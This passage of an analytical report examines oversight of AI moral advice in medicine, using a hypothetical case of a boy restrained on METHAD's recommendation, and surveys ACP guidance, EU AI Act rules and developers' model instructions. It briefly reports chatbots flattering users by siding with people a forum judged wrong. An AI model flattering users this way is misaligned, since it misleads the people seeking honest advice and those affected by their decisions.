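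The hospital's record of earlier rejections matters because staff may never have disagreed with the system, even where policy allows it. Di Palma and colleagues call human oversight superficial if the person in charge lacks the training, time, information or authority to challenge the system. They hold clinicians responsible for checking important output and explaining its effect, and organisations responsible for choosing, configuring and monitoring the system.

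A record of the ethicists' reasons would be new. METHAD learned from numerical verdicts, which don't show the reasoning behind them, so nobody can question it. If the ethicists had written that they would treat the child with leukaemia because a 10-year-old can't yet grasp what dying means, an investigator would see at once that the verdict did not apply to a patient who could.

METHAD's designers meant patients to help enter their own details where possible. If the boy had sat beside the nurse, he could have caught one of the faults by objecting to "moderately capable". Having a say might have mattered to him even if the recommendation had stayed the same. Meier and colleagues cite research in which people cared as much about a fair process as about a fair outcome, even when they disagreed with the result.

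Keeping records also creates risks. A log of a frightened teenager's reasons for refusing treatment is sensitive, and Di Palma and colleagues warn against copying more of this material than necessary. Staff who expect an investigation may also write what they think the investigator wants to read. A doctor can type "considered patient's wishes" without having considered them, so an investigator would need to talk to the people involved too.

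### Professional guidance

The American College of Physicians, whose 163,000 members are mostly internal medicine specialists and trainees, published a position paper on AI at the start of September 2026. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) reproduces the paper's four positions. The College holds that AI must support the relationship between patient and physician. Physicians must recommit to the skills of caring for people and learn to use AI properly. AI that supports a medical decision should not replace the physician's independent judgement. Physicians must also work with hospitals to find and reduce bias.

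The College agrees with Constantinescu and colleagues about machines. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the College's argument that AI can't be accountable to patients or appreciate what an individual patient values over time. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) adds that the College wants AI to act autonomously only rarely, in simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a way to bring in a clinician. By that standard, a program should not decide whether to hold the boy down.

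The College leaves the details of disclosure to the physician's judgement but recommends erring towards telling patients. *Ethics and AI in Healthcare* (DeCamp, 2025), a conference handout by the lead author of the College's paper, notes that the American Medical Association has proposed similar guidelines, under which doctors would disclose AI's part in a clinical decision and document it in the patient's health record.

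The College wrote its paper about medical AI in general, including programs that take notes and read mammograms, so applying it to moral advice takes some interpretation. The paper also depends on things that don't exist yet, such as validated measures of fairness and standard labels that summarise how a model works. The College does not license doctors, so it can't stop a doctor who ignores the paper from practising.

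Ethicists have even less guidance. In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, an August editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Stroud and Sharp (2026) expect ethicists to use AI agents to summarise patients' records, find relevant laws, and provide a second opinion on hard cases. These agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Stroud and Sharp leave individual practitioners to decide which of these tools are appropriate for their work.

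Having an ethicist choose the program is reasonable if it looks up the law on consent, because the ethicist can check the result. It works poorly for a program that gives second opinions on moral questions, since no ethicist working alone could test one on hundreds of cases. Stroud and Sharp think such systems might be most useful to staff in places with no ethics service, but those places have no ethicist to choose the tool.

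### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, and the duties it imposes depend mostly on what a system is for. It took effect in stages, and in July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed some of the most demanding rules. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Applies from | Would it cover the advice about the boy? |
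|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception | 2 February 2025 | Only if the system harmfully manipulated somebody |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes, for staff who used a chatbot |
| Logging, human oversight and other duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only if the program counts as a medical device |

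The disclosure rule is in force, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. But it protects only the person who talks to the machine. If a nurse consults a chatbot about the boy, the provider must make sure she knows it is a machine, though she almost certainly knows that already. The rule does not require her to tell the boy that she consulted it.

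The duties for high-risk systems would have helped him most. They include assessing risks, using good data, logging the system's activity so that people can trace its results, and providing for human oversight. The European Commission's list of high-risk uses includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and helping courts to prepare rulings, but not giving moral advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change it.

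A program like METHAD might still qualify as part of a medical device. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain under the high-risk rules after the Omnibus. But Di Palma and colleagues point out that health software is not high-risk just because a hospital uses it, since much depends on its intended purpose. A company might avoid the high-risk duties by saying that its program helps staff think about ethics, which does not sound medical, rather than that the same program recommends whether to give a treatment. A general chatbot not sold for medical use would be even harder to bring under these rules.

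National law can go further. Di Palma and colleagues report that a 2025 Italian law gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves decisions to health professionals. In an Italian hospital, the boy would have had a good claim to be told about the program. The law does not by itself require a separate consent form for every use of AI. How much the staff must explain depends on how far the program influenced his treatment.

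### What developers tell their models

Most people who ask a machine about a moral problem use a general chatbot outside any hospital. The most detailed rules for the chatbot's answers come from the company that made it.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly by offering balanced perspectives and being wary of promoting its own views. Claude should by default keep its opinion to itself on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as abortion. But Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a kind of dishonesty. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

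OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models to be objective about questions of value and to describe the significant positions fairly, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. It also tells them not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

Either set of instructions should lead a chatbot to give the boy's nurses the case for each side and leave the decision to them. Both would also let it be blunt with the woman whose husband monitors her phone. So on paper, the developers have adopted much of what Lara and Deckers wanted, while allowing a plain answer when the case is clear.

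However, instructions don't guarantee behaviour. The models that sided with people a forum had judged to be in the wrong came from companies that did not want flattery either. The documents also mainly govern the conversation with the user, and the boy is not the user. He has nobody to complain to under either company's document if a chatbot helps persuade his nurses to use force.

### Which requirements nobody enforces

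None of these rules holds the machine responsible for a decision, and all of them favour telling people when they are dealing with AI. They differ mainly in whom they protect and in the consequences for breaking them.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Who enforces it for moral advice in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user that the advisor is a machine | The EU and Anthropic | EU and national authorities |
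| Tell the patient that staff used one | The College, the American Medical Association and Italy | Nobody, outside places with a law like Italy's |
| Leave the decision to a person | The College and Italy, and the EU in part for high-risk systems | Nobody in most places |
| Give that person the time, information and authority to disagree | Di Palma and colleagues | Nobody |
| Keep records that show how the advice came about | The American Medical Association and Di Palma and colleagues, and the EU for high-risk systems | Nobody |
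| Show that the moral advice is good | None of them sets a test | Nobody |

Ordinary law still applies to some of this. A court could find a doctor negligent or a hospital liable for the boy's injuries, and a licensing board could discipline the doctor. But courts and boards usually act after the harm, and they would need records that nobody was required to keep.

Disclosure is the only requirement that authorities now enforce specifically for AI advice, and it is also the easiest to satisfy, since a company can meet it with a line of text above the chat window. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) warn against expecting too much from disclosure, which serves patients' autonomy but can't make deficient care acceptable. The nurses would still have held the boy down if they had told him about the program on the first night, though he would have known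 whom to be angry with.

Until the law changes, a hospital can create some of the missing duties by contract. It could refuse to buy an advisor unless the company agreed to log every recommendation, disclose its test results by age group, report known faults, and pay for any harm those faults cause. No such contract covers a nurse who consults a free chatbot on her own phone, and the hospital may never find out that she did.
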